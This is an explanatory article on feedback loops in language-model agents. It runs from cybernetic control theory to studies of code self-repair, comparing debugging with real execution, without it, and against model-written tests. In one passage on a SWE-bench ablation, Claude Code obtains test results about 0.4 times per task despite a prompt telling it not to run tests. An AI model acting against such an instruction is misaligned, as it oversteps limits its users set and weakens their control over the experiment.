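# Environmental feedback and self-generated text as comparators in language-model agent loops

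## What a comparator does, and three ways it can lie outside a model

A language model is a program trained to continue text. A language-model agent runs the model in a loop. The model writes something, often a command or code, gets text back, and writes again from the longer text. The text it gets back may come from outside the model, such as an error message from running the code or a page from a search engine. It may also be only the model's earlier writing, as when a user asks it to recheck an answer and adds no other information.

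People call both arrangements feedback loops, and in one sense both are. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals that took shape in the 1940s, has a narrower term, negative feedback, for loops that correct errors. In negative feedback, a measured gap from some reference state drives changes that shrink the gap. Whether a model that reads only its own text can have negative feedback depends on what such a loop needs, and a household thermostat is a simple example with all the necessary parts.

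### The thermostat and the open window

When someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C, that setting is the reference state, r. A sensor measures the room's actual temperature, y. A comparator inside the thermostat subtracts y from r to produce the error signal, e = r − y, which controls the heater. As the room warms, y rises and the error shrinks. Anything else that changes the temperature is a disturbance. In *Living Control Systems*, Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025) use the thermostat to introduce an experiment on honey bees, and give the weather, a hot oven and an open window as examples of disturbances. The thermostat doesn't need to detect an open window separately, because any disturbance that matters shows up in y.

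Suppose two identical rooms are both at 20 °C, with their dials set to 20. Each room loses 2 degrees through its walls every quarter of an hour (for simplicity, the same at any temperature). Each heater puts back those 2 degrees plus half the error its comparator computes. One heater gets y from a thermometer. The other has no thermometer, so it calculates what the temperature should be from the heat it has supplied and the usual loss through the walls, and its comparator subtracts that forecast from 20. The two rooms behave identically as long as nothing disturbs them. Then somebody opens a window in each for half an hour, and both rooms lose a further 2 degrees per quarter hour.

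| Minutes | Window | Thermometer room, °C | Its reported error | Forecast room, °C | Its forecast, °C | Its reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | opens | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 | open | 18 | 2 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | shuts | 17 | 3 | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| 45 | shut | 18.5 | 1.5 | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | shut | 19.25 | 0.75 | 16 | 20 | 0 |

In the first quarter of an hour, both rooms gain 2 degrees and lose 4. The thermometer then reads 18, so the error is 2, the heater supplies 3 degrees, and the room falls only to 17. Once the window is shut, the error of 3 makes the heater supply 3.5 degrees while the room loses 2, and the error halves every quarter of an hour from then on. In the forecast room, the forecast is always 20 + 2 − 2 = 20. The reported error is therefore zero, the heater keeps supplying 2 degrees, and the room falls to 16 and stays there. Nothing in the forecast heater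 is broken. It has a reference state, a comparator and the same correction rule as the other heater, but its comparator subtracts the forecast from 20 instead of the room's actual temperature.

Wiener (1950) illustrated this distinction with an elevator in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. If the outer door opens because the elevator should have arrived, a passenger may step into an empty shaft, so the door must open only when the elevator is actually there. For Wiener, feedback means controlling a machine by its "actual performance" rather than its expected performance. The forecast heater runs on expected performance, so nothing reveals its mistakes. *When does a control system compute?* (2026), which analyses controllers as computers, describes the signal from the physical equipment as a "reality check" on errors of calculation. A better formula would help, and an internal predictor of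 this kind (a forward model) could account for windows, but it would still miss the oven. Feedback is most useful where the controller's model is incomplete, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes in its chapter on control.

A thermometer does not guarantee recovery, though. Had the windows stayed open, the thermometer room would have levelled off at 16, where half the error just covers the extra loss, while the forecast room went on getting colder. Recovery also depends on how strongly the heater responds. With the window shut, a heater that adds K × e of extra heat for an error e leaves an error of (1 − K)e a quarter of an hour later. At K = 0.5, an error of 3 becomes 1.5. At K = 2.5, in a heater that could also cool, it becomes −4.5 and then 6.75, and the room swings between too hot and too cold by growing amounts even though every measurement is perfect.

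### Signals from the goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow built a theory of purpose on loops like the thermometer heater's. The paper came out of war work. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had tried and failed to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, and the attempt set Wiener thinking about systems that act to close the gap between their present state and an intended one.

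The 1943 paper defines purposeful behavior as behavior that may be interpreted as directed to a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly motion is not directed to any particular final condition. According to the paper, "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back," because "some signals from the goal are necessary" at some time to direct the behavior toward it. Philosophers have disputed this account of purpose, but the claim depends on a distinction that is relevant to language models.

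Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that engineers use "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output returns as input. In their example, an electrical amplifier, the returned part has the same sign as the original signal, so this positive feedback adds to the input without correcting it. In the restricted sense, the machine's error relative to a goal controls its behavior, and signals from the goal restrain outputs that would otherwise overshoot it.

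Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, quantified the difference using loop gain, which is the size and sign of a change after one trip round the loop, relative to the original change. At zero gain, output does not return to input, and the system is open-loop. At any other gain output does return, but the effect depends on the gain. A gain of +0.5 doubles the effect of a disturbance, a gain of +0.9 multiplies it by ten, and at +1 or above the loop is unstable. At −30, a typical figure from Powers's experiments with people steering a bar on a screen, about 3 percent of the disturbance gets through.

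The 1943 paper uses a snake's strike as an example of action without feedback about its results. A snake may strike at a frog with no visual or other signal from the prey once the movement has started, because nerve impulses would not have time to travel from the eye through the nervous system to the muscles. Later biology supports this. According to *Using natricine snakes to test how prey type and size affect predatory behaviors and performance*, many snake strikes are too short to leave much opportunity for feedback, and information gathered before the strike may select among preset motor programs. A snake striking this way cannot correct for a disturbance, such as the prey moving. *Rattlesnakes are extremely fast and variable when striking at kangaroo rats in nature* describes eight strikes at wild kangaroo rats. Four missed, two of them because the rat moved out of the way, in 24 milliseconds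 in one case and 30 in the other.

The paper says that all purposeful behavior requires negative feedback, but it also describes a class of purposeful behavior without feedback, which includes the snake's strike at a frog. The two claims can be reconciled through the words "at some time", since light from the frog reaches the snake before the strike and the snake goes without it only during the strike. A model writing a long answer from a prompt is in a similar position, except that it keeps receiving its own words as input while it writes.

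### What comes back to a language model

A language model generates text in a loop. The model uses the text so far, called its context, to compute a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Software samples one token and appends it to the context, and the model computes again from the longer text. All output therefore becomes input, which is feedback in the broad sense, even without tools.

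An agent adds a slower loop around this one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool, for example to list the files in a directory. The harness carries out any such request, appends the tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user.

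*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of agents that repeat actions they have just seen fail, writes one turn of this loop as

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

where C is the context, a the action the model wrote, o the observation that the environment returned, and ⊕ stands for appending. The two items in the brackets have different origins. The model determined a. An interpreter, a file system or a search engine determined o, and that makes o an outside signal. Take o away and the loop still runs, as Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ aₜ. This is the situation of a model rereading its own answer.

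Returning output as input does not by itself show that the reduced loop corrects anything. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran loops in which each output became the next input and measured how far the meaning moved each round. The texts settled into a stable cluster when the model was told to paraphrase, but drifted and never settled when the same model was told to negate. Settling alone does not show control, because nobody had set where the paraphrases would settle. If someone replaced a settled sentence about cats with one about dogs, the next round would have only the sentence about dogs to paraphrase and no way to recover the original.

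The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers* makes a related criticism of the usual definition of feedback as output passed back to become input. That definition leaves out what Wiener meant by feedback, the difference between an intended pattern and the motion actually performed. In the anti-aircraft device, the feedback also came from the movements of the aircraft, not from the machine.

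### Outside in which respect?

The term "external comparator" is ambiguous because the measurement, the reference, and the comparison can each come from inside or outside a system. A thermostat measures the air in the room and gets its reference from the homeowner, both outside the device, but it does the subtraction inside its case. The forecast heater differs from the thermostat only in its measurement. Someone who says that a correcting loop needs an external comparator may therefore mean that it needs a thermometer, an owner, or a separate device to do the subtracting, and one can accept any of these claims without accepting the others.

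Researchers who study human control have argued for decades about whether the comparator belongs inside the person or in the environment. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* includes two diagrams of the same loop. The first, from the tradition of research on pilots and other operators, puts the reference and the comparator in the environment, so the person responds to an error that arrives from outside. The second, which Marken prefers, puts both inside the person. Powers had argued for the inside placement with the example of a pilot who keeps the artificial horizon above its mark while deliberately losing altitude. The instrument shows a position, which is an error only relative to what the pilot intends.

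Agents use both arrangements. When a test fails with a message that it expected 5 and got 7, the testing software has already made the comparison, and the model receives an error signal from outside. When a program merely prints 7, the signal still comes from outside, but it is only a measurement, and any comparison with what the user wanted is left to the model.

Recent attempts to describe agents in the language of control disagree about which component is the controller. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as the controller and the model as open-loop, with no mechanism for self-correction beyond the return path that the harness builds from observations. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats the model as the regulator and the observation as its feedback signal. These are choices of definition more than findings,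 and both papers identify the measurement with o. Zhang and colleagues' stronger claim, that the model has no other way to correct itself, does not follow from the formalism. The model's earlier text is also in its context, and whether the model can find a mistake there is an empirical question.

The reference needs separate treatment because a prompt supplies one from outside the model even when no outside signal follows. A user who asks for a working program and afterwards says only "check it again" has given the model a reference but no new information about whether the program works. The model may not adopt that reference, however. Powers pointed out that an experimenter has no direct access to a human subject's reference and can only instruct the subject, who may or may not comply. Likewise, a model's revisions may tend toward a condition different from the one in the prompt.

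### Goals in the text and goals elsewhere

How much the cut wire matters depends on the goal. Length, topic, rhyme and the absence of a forbidden word are properties of the text itself, so a model that gets its text back also gets the variable to be measured. This is true even when chance affects the output. If the model samples an improbable word, the next step starts from that word and not from the likelier one, which is actual performance by Wiener's standard. The measurement may be crude, since a model that receives text in fragments can easily miscount words. The model also cannot take back a token it has emitted and can only write a correction or a new version afterwards. But the structure of the loop still allows negative feedback for goals like these.

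Getting a program to run is another sort of goal, because success depends on the interpreter, the installed libraries and the files on a particular machine as well as the program's text. A model can predict the result by tracing the code, and for ten lines of arithmetic the prediction may be as good as a run. For a large program on an unfamiliar machine, the prediction may be wrong, and without running the program the model has no measurement to correct it.

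The border between the two sorts is not sharp. A patient reader could check a completed sudoku from the page alone, since the rules and digits are all there, though a model may check it badly. The date of a battle is a clearer case, since rereading a sentence that contains the date adds no new evidence about the battle.

### The disturbance test

It is hard to tell whether a loop is correcting a behavior just by watching the behavior. Marken retells a parable by the psychologist William James in which iron filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet. A card in front of the magnet stops the filings, but Romeo does whatever gets him past a wall. The disturbance test uses this difference by pushing the measured variable off its reference and checking whether the system brings it back. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, an article on evaluating psychological therapies, describes how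 to use the test in research. The investigator guesses which variable a person is controlling and disturbs it systematically. If the person removes the effect of the disturbance, that supports the guess. Otherwise, the investigator needs a new one.

Jones and colleagues trained 14 bees to fly to a drop of sugar solution on an orange dot, then placed a fan 20 centimetres away, blowing at 3.6 metres per second from the front, the left or the right. With the fan on, 13 bees landed on every trial. These bees tried various approaches and came to favour flying straight into the wind. The other bee, which had landed every time in still air, never landed with the fan on.

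That one failure is hard to interpret, because a strong enough push will defeat even a system that does control the variable. A pass can also be misleading. A colder room loses heat more slowly, so in a real room the temperature would drift back toward 20 after the window shut even if the forecast heater's output stayed the same. A return to the reference counts as correction only if the system changed its behavior because of the push.

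The test can be used to judge any agent loop, provided the experimenter specifies what is being changed. The experimenter can plant an error in the text, such as a wrong digit in a half-finished sum, or change the world outside the text, for instance by swapping a library for a version in which some function has a new name. A loop with no outside signal must fail the test when the change is in the world. No experiment is needed to show this, because the model draws its next action from a distribution π(· | Cₜ) that depends only on the context. If the swap leaves the context unchanged, every possible output keeps the probability it had before, however capable the model is. The model may happen to have written code that works with either version, but then there was no error to recover from. A planted error does change the context, and only experiments can show whether a model then repairs it,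 ignores it or builds on it.

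## Debugging code with and without running it

Programming is well suited to comparing loops with and without an outside signal, because an experimenter can turn off the interpreter and keep almost everything else the same. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) came close to doing this. Its newest model was the original GPT-4, so the scores are out of date. The comparison is still useful because the same models worked on the same problems with similar kinds of feedback, both with and without running tests.

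### One turn of Self-Debugging

Self-Debugging needs no extra training. The prompt contains a few worked examples of debugging, which the model imitates in turns of up to three steps. The model writes a program (generation) and may then describe what the program does (explanation). A message about whether the program is correct then enters the context (feedback). If the message is unfavourable, the model writes a new version. The loop ends after a favourable message or ten turns, although successful runs mostly took three turns or fewer.

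Chen and colleagues tried several kinds of feedback. The simplest is a sentence stating that the model's program is right, or that it is wrong and needs fixing. Unit-test feedback adds the results of running unit tests, which are short pieces of code that call the program with a fixed input and compare its output with an expected value. With code explanation, the model adds its own line-by-line account of the program, much as programmers find bugs by explaining their code to a rubber duck.

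The remaining kind is called an execution trace, which is misleading because a trace is normally a record of a run. Here the model writes the trace itself, predicting each intermediate step without running the code. Models often get these predictions wrong. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026), which tests repair with real traces, cites these errors as the reason for using real traces.

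Two of the benchmarks have unit tests. TransCoder has 560 C++ functions to translate into Python, with ten tests for each, and the model sees all ten. MBPP has 500 short Python problems with three tests each. The model sees one test per problem, and the other two stay hidden for scoring.

Suppose a C++ function divides the integer 7 by the integer 2. C++ gives 3, but a word-for-word Python translation gives 3.5. If a test expects 3, the test contains the reference value. Running the Python code produces the measurement, 3.5, and the testing software compares the two. Without the run, the model still has the 3 in its context, but it has to work out the 3.5 itself.

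### The same models with the interpreter and without it

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Best" means the highest score among the kinds of feedback, which slightly inflates the results for both conditions. Codex here is an early OpenAI model for code, not the current agent of the same name.

| | First attempt | No test runs, bare verdict | No test runs, best | Test runs, bare verdict | Test runs, best |
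|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4 | 83.4 | 83.9 | 89.3 | 92.5 |
| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 90.4 |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 57.6 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 70.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 74.2 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |

Running the tests gave the higher score in every row. On TransCoder, Codex ended with 68 more correct programs than it started with when the tests ran, and 20 more when they did not.

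One reason for the difference has nothing to do with repair. Let a be the share of first attempts that are right. Over a whole run, suppose that the feedback flags a share d of the wrong programs, and that revision repairs a share f of those. Suppose that it also flags a share m of the right programs by mistake, and that revision breaks a share b of those. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·d·f − a·m·b

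Running all ten TransCoder tests makes d = 1 and m = 0. The harness triggers a revision only after a test fails, so a program that passes stays as it is and the score cannot fall. The gain is (1 − a)·f, which implies that revision repaired about 62 percent of Codex's wrong programs. On MBPP, the single visible test is a weaker check because a program can pass it and still fail the hidden ones.

Without test runs, the model has to decide which programs to flag, and it can miss wrong programs or flag correct ones. GPT-3.5 stayed at 89.1 on TransCoder whatever the feedback. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in its first answers, which corresponds to a d close to zero in the formula. Codex flagged correct programs on MBPP. With only its own bare verdict as feedback, it fell from 61.4 to 57.6, a net loss of 19 problems, so it must have broken at least about 6 percent of the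 programs it had originally got right.

In the bare-verdict column with test runs, the tests ran but the model was told only whether its program had passed. This single bit per turn produced 8.9 of the 12.1 points Codex gained on TransCoder, but only 3.6 of the 13.1 points GPT-4 gained. Most of GPT-4's gain came when the message included the test results. The experiment does not show why the two models differed so much.

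The gains without test runs are smaller, but most are above zero, and there are at least two reasons to expect this. First, some evidence of a bug is visible in the text. According to Chen and colleagues, reordering a function's arguments or matching their types would fix over 10 percent of the first programs on MBPP, and a model can notice either problem by comparing the visible test with its function header. Second, models trace short programs most reliably, which may be why asking Codex for an imagined trace, instead of only a verdict, turned its loss on MBPP into a gain of 4.8 points.

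Prediction works less well when the bug comes from a mistake about how the language works. If a model writes 7/2 in Python as though the result were 3, it will probably write 3 in its predicted trace as well, and the trace will then agree with the test. Over 30 percent of the successful repairs on TransCoder dealt with differences between the two programming languages. The paper notes that running the code makes these differences more obvious.

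### The database queries did run

The third benchmark, Spider, asks for a database query in SQL that answers a question in English. It has no unit tests, so it is easy to read the Spider results as debugging without any outside signal. The paper encourages this reading when it says that runs without test execution make models rely on themselves, as in the Spider experiments.

Here, however, the harness executed each query and put the resulting table into the context (only the first two rows, if there were more). The model then explained the query, compared the explanation with the user's question and decided whether the query was right. The measurement therefore came from the database and the reference from the question, while the model made the comparison.

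In one example from the paper, the task is to find customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as order status. The first query joins the two conditions with OR, so it also returns customers who have only one of them. The second uses AND, which no single order can satisfy, so it returns an empty table. The third correctly finds the customers who appear in both of two separate lists, one for each status. The empty table is a strong hint that something is wrong, but the first query's table is a much weaker hint because it contains real customer names in the right number of columns.

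Some mistakes on Spider could be found from the text alone, without a table. In another example, the question asks for countries where English and French are official languages, but the query omits the word "official". The model found the omission by comparing its explanation with the question.

Codex's overall score on Spider rose from 81.3 to 84.1 with explanations, with a 9-point gain on the hardest questions, but stayed at 81.3 with a bare verdict. The other models gained about one point or less. The runs without execution covered only TransCoder and MBPP, so the paper doesn't show how much of Codex's gain came from the tables rather than the explanations.

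### Repair or a fresh attempt

All the gains so far are measured against a single attempt. Models write different programs when sampled repeatedly, so a second try without feedback would have solved some of those problems. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared repair with drawing the same total number of fresh programs.

In their setup, a model writes some programs, the tests run, and each failing program goes back to the model with an error message. The model explains the failure and writes a repair. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each one once, its pass rate on APPS, a collection of programming challenges, was 1.05 times that of an equal number of fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each, the ratio was 0.97. A larger and more varied set of first programs is more likely to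 contain one that is nearly right, and if a program is far from right, most of its ten repairs will fail.

The tests checked the fresh programs too, so this comparison does not show that execution feedback is worth little, although it is sometimes read that way. Sampling until a program passes is also a loop with an outside signal. The testing software is the comparator, and the harness uses its result to accept a program or count it as a failure, but the result never enters the model's context. Olausson and colleagues measured how much the error message helps the model write its next program, beyond the benefit of having tests to pick out a good one.

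The difference would matter after a disturbance such as the renamed library function. Fresh sampling would succeed only if the model happened to write the new name, whereas a model that reads an error message about the missing function can use it to revise its next program.

A model that knows its program failed may still make the wrong change. Olausson and colleagues took 40 failing programs written by GPT-4 and had 16 human programmers explain what was wrong, with two explanations for each program. GPT-4 then attempted repairs from the human explanations and from its own. 52.6 percent of the repairs passed with the human explanations, compared with 33.3 percent with GPT-4's. On competition-level problems, the figures were 14.7 and 3.7 percent. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, against 7 of 80 for the programmers. Both conditions used the same failing programs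 and the same outside verdict on them, so the gap reflects how much worse GPT-4 was at working out why the programs had failed.

Two experiments from 2026 add a placebo condition. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small code models up to eight retries on an extended version of MBPP. The models were tested under four conditions, in which they saw: the original problem alone; their failed program with a notice that it was wrong, which served as the placebo; the failed program with the real test output; or the failed program and test output with an instruction to diagnose the fault first. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9 percent of problems when it saw only the original problem and 68.8 percent in each of the other conditions. Across three model sizes, real test output improved results over the placebo by 0 to 2.6 points, and none of these differences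 was statistically significant.

The failed program itself seems to have caused the harm. Models that saw it returned a nearly identical program in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent for models that started afresh. The harm was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, and at 7 billion parameters the conditions were roughly tied. Verma also points out that the measured effect depends heavily on the baseline. Test feedback appears to help the smallest model by 12.2 points compared with a single attempt, but hurts it by 6.1 points compared with an equal number of fresh attempts.

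İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found something similar in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 290 hard cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed. The models solved 26 cases with fresh sampling, 8 when shown their failed code, and 26 when also given facts from the test run. With generic bullet points in place of the facts, they solved only 11, so the content of the feedback did seem to matter here, contrary to Verma's result. This evidence is thin, though, because the advantage of real facts over generic bullets reversed in a small separate sample.

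Larger models appear to make better use of error messages. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, returned error messages to seven models, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters up to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Compared with a single attempt, all seven improved by 16 to 30 points on a version of MBPP. Their scores could not have fallen, because the tests that produced the messages also decided success. But Arimbur also compared repair with fresh sampling and concluded that repair becomes more advantageous as models become more capable, which fits Verma's trend.

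In the same experiments, models repaired about 77 percent of name errors, where the message identifies the undefined variable, and about 45 percent of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong result. An assertion error reports a gap between the actual and expected values but usually doesn't indicate which line caused it.

### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents work on whole software projects, making dozens of tool calls per task. The performance gap between agents that run code and agents that don't persists in some experiments and nearly disappears in others. Much of this variation seems to depend on whether the agent has something reliable to compare the results with.

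The gap between debugging with and without running the code is large when the program's text doesn't show whether it meets the goal. In *KernelBench* (2025), models write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, and are scored on how many are both correct and faster than a standard version. Speed depends on the chip, so rereading the code can give only an estimate. On one set of problems, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 36 to 72 percent over ten turns in which it received execution results and timing measurements. Some of that gain may be due to the extra attempts.

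*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct ablation on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent must write a checker, a program that scans other programs for a certain kind of security flaw. It gets the code from before and after a real flaw was fixed, so it knows that a good checker should report the flaw in the old version and report nothing in the new one. The agent succeeded on 39.7 percent of 300 tasks with normal feedback, and on 13.3 percent when the experimenters hid the execution feedback.

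The agent made almost the same number of tool calls in both conditions, about 72 per successful task, so it did not give up early. The share of checkers that built fell from 92.7 to 67.3 percent, and the share that distinguished the old version from the new fell from 90.7 to 41.7 percent. The 26-point gap is only a rough estimate of the value of execution, because the run with normal feedback was done earlier and, as He et al. warn, other conditions differed between the two runs.

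*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the most careful ablation of the group, is evidence against this. It tested three agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, the prompt told them not to run tests, and the software that the projects depend on was missing. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed in two sets of 100 tasks, called Lite and Verified.

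| Agent and model | Lite, no runs | Lite, free runs | Verified, no runs | Verified, free runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 74 | 73 | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7 | 6 | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents scored 1.25 points higher on average when they could run code freely, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even under the ban on running code, Claude Code obtained a usable test result about 0.4 times per task, compared with about five times when it could run code freely. But when Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands directly, Claude Code fixed 63 bugs on Verified, only four fewer than with free runs. With 100 tasks per set, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of a few points, and only one of the six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a five-point gap.

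Memorization could explain the lack of a gap, since the benchmark's bugs and their fixes are public. Qwen2.5-Coder, whose training data predates the release of Verified, also shows no gap. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because the model's low scores leave little room for a gap.

Judging from the logs, a better explanation is that reading the code was enough to fix many of these bugs. The commercial agents found the right file in over 95 percent of the bugs they fixed in both conditions, and more than half of all their attempts consisted of a single edit. The agents banned from running code still got an outside signal from opening files and searching the project, and lacked only information about what the code does when it runs.

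Running the code also didn't help much with the bugs that the agents failed to fix. The official tests were hidden in both conditions, so the agents had to choose or write their own. For 81 percent of the bugs that Claude Code checked with a run but failed to fix in either condition, its own tests passed at least once. For Codex, the figure was 100 percent. The interpreter's output correctly showed what the program did, but the agents were comparing it with the wrong expectation.

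*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where the expectation is right. An agent wrote a patch for a SWE-bench bug and then received the results of tests from the answer key, which fail on the buggy code and pass once it is properly fixed. The agent could revise up to five times. GPT-5.6's score rose from 81.5 to 89.7 percent on Verified and from 61.6 to 73.4 percent on the harder Pro set. A much smaller Qwen model's score rose from 61.2 to 69.4 percent on Verified.

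The agents could already run code while writing the first patch, so these gains are in addition to any benefit from ordinary execution. The models differ from those in Lin's experiment, and the figures include the benefit of extra attempts, which Tao and colleagues did not compare with fresh sampling. Even so, 8 to 12 points is a large gain for agents that already had an interpreter, and the most obvious addition is a correct reference that software can check. In ordinary work no such reference is available, and an agent that needs tests for the requested behaviour often has to write them itself.

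## Testing code against expectations the model wrote

When an agent writes its own tests, the interpreter still accurately measures what the code does, and testing software still compares the result with the expected value. However, that expected value is the model's guess at what the user wants.

A loop like this can contain negative feedback. If someone damages a program that passes the model's tests, the tests fail, and the model has a measured gap to close between the program's actual and expected results. But the corrections tend to move the program toward the expectations the model wrote into the tests, including the mistaken ones.

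### The same loop with two sets of tests

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, ran this loop on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Each model wrote a program and ten tests based on the problem description. If the program failed any test, the model received either just the fact that it had failed or also the input, expected output and actual output, and then revised the program. The loop ran for at most two rounds.

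The problems came from MBPP, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python functions, and LiveCodeBench collects harder problems from programming competitions. A plus sign, as in HumanEval+, marks a version with many more hidden tests for scoring.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.0 percent of HumanEval+ at the first attempt. After two rounds of feedback detailing its failures on oracle tests, which come from the benchmark and have correct expected outputs, it solved 94.5 percent. After two rounds of the same kind of feedback from tests it had written itself, it solved 79.3 percent. The interpreter's output accurately showed what the programs did in both conditions, so measurement accuracy cannot explain the difference.

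### One wrong answer in ten

On HumanEval, about 89 percent of the expected outputs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote were right, as were 90 percent of GPT-4o's. But a program had to pass all ten tests, so a single wrong expected output would fail a correct program. Only 57 percent of Claude's test suites and 59 percent of GPT-4o's were entirely correct.

If the errors had been spread at random, only about 35 percent of the ten-test suites would have been entirely correct (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The errors must therefore cluster on certain problems, perhaps those that the model misread. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of ten, the share of entirely correct suites fell from 59 to 48 percent, because each extra test is another chance for an error.

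Chen, Tao and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o broke a correct program to match a wrong test it had written. The function had to return the largest index at which an element of a list is smaller than the one before it. For the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, the program correctly returned 4, counting from 0, but GPT-4o's test expected 1. When shown the mismatch, the model rewrote the program to return the first such index instead of the last. The new program passes that test and gives the right answer on both examples in the problem description, where only the word "largest" reveals the mistake.

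### Why false alarms pile up on easy problems

The effect of a faulty test suite depends on how many programs were correct to begin with. The following illustrative calculation for GPT-4o assumes that tests and programs go wrong independently, that a faulty suite always fails a correct program, and that every wrong program fails its tests.

On HumanEval, scored with its original tests, about 92 of every 100 first programs were right, and 41 percent of the model-written test suites were faulty. At that rate, about 38 of the 92 right programs would fail their suites, along with all 8 wrong ones, so about four in five of the 46 failures would be false alarms. If only 33 of 100 programs were right, as on LiveCodeBench's medium problems, and the suites were no worse, about 14 right programs would fail along with 67 wrong ones, and only about one failure in six would be a false alarm.

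The measured results follow the same pattern. The table shows GPT-4o's first programs, their failures on the tests it wrote, and the percentage-point change in its score after one round of revision.

| Problems | Programs right at first, % | Right programs that failed, % | Alarms that were false, % | Change, bare verdict | Change, failure details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 87.8 | 38 | 77 | −0.6 | −3.7 |
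| LiveCodeBench, easy | 89.3 | 63 | 87 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 33.1 | 85 | 30 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.0 | 100 | 6 | 0.0 | +2.6 |

GPT-4o's test suites got worse as the problems got harder, so 30 percent of the alarms on medium problems were false, rather than the 17 percent in the illustration. Most alarms on medium and hard problems were still true because most of the programs were wrong.

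The paper appears to misstate this result in one sentence, which says that false alarms outnumber true ones on medium and hard problems. In the paper's chart, 28.0 percent of GPT-4o's programs for medium problems were right but failed the tests, and 64.6 percent were wrong and failed. The sentence also contradicts the explanation that follows it, which says that alarms are more often correct on harder problems.

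By the formula from the previous section, the score rises only when f/b, the repair rate divided by the breakage rate, exceeds the ratio of false alarms to true ones. GPT-4o had 3.4 false alarms for every true one on HumanEval+ and 0.43 on medium problems. To raise the score on HumanEval+, revision therefore had to be more than 3.4 times as likely to repair a wrong program as to break a right one.

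A low share of false alarms does not guarantee a gain, because programs for hard problems are also hard to repair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially solved 16.4 percent of the hard problems, but the tests it wrote rejected all of those correct programs. Only about one in six of its alarms was false, yet after two rounds of repair with failure details, its score had fallen by about half, to 8.6 percent.

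### A wrong number does more harm than a wrong verdict

The harm from a false alarm can depend heavily on what the feedback contains. Claude's tests failed 62 correct programs on HumanEval+. When the harness reported only that these programs were wrong, Claude's score fell by one problem after a round of revision. When it reported the failed test, the score fell by 13 problems, so Claude must have broken at least a fifth of the 62 programs. A model given only the verdict still has to work out from the problem description what the program should do, whereas a model given a wrong expected output is directed to make a specific change to the program's behaviour. On the same benchmark, however, Llama 3's score fell slightly more with the bare verdict than with the test details.

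Wrong expected outputs also make repair harder when the program really is buggy. *Nexus* (2025) describes a system in which several model agents use execution to decide the expected outputs. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-Mini had one attempt to repair each buggy HumanEval program after seeing a failed test. It repaired 28.4 percent of the programs when the expected outputs came straight from a model and 69.3 percent when they came from Nexus. All the programs were buggy at the start, so tests that wrongly fail correct programs cannot explain the difference.

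### Execution traces without a verdict

Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried leaving out the expected outputs. They divided each program into short blocks, ran it on an input the model had chosen, and recorded the variables before and after each block. The model received this trace without a verdict and had to judge each block against the problem description. These traces came from real runs, unlike the imagined traces in the original Self-Debugging experiments.

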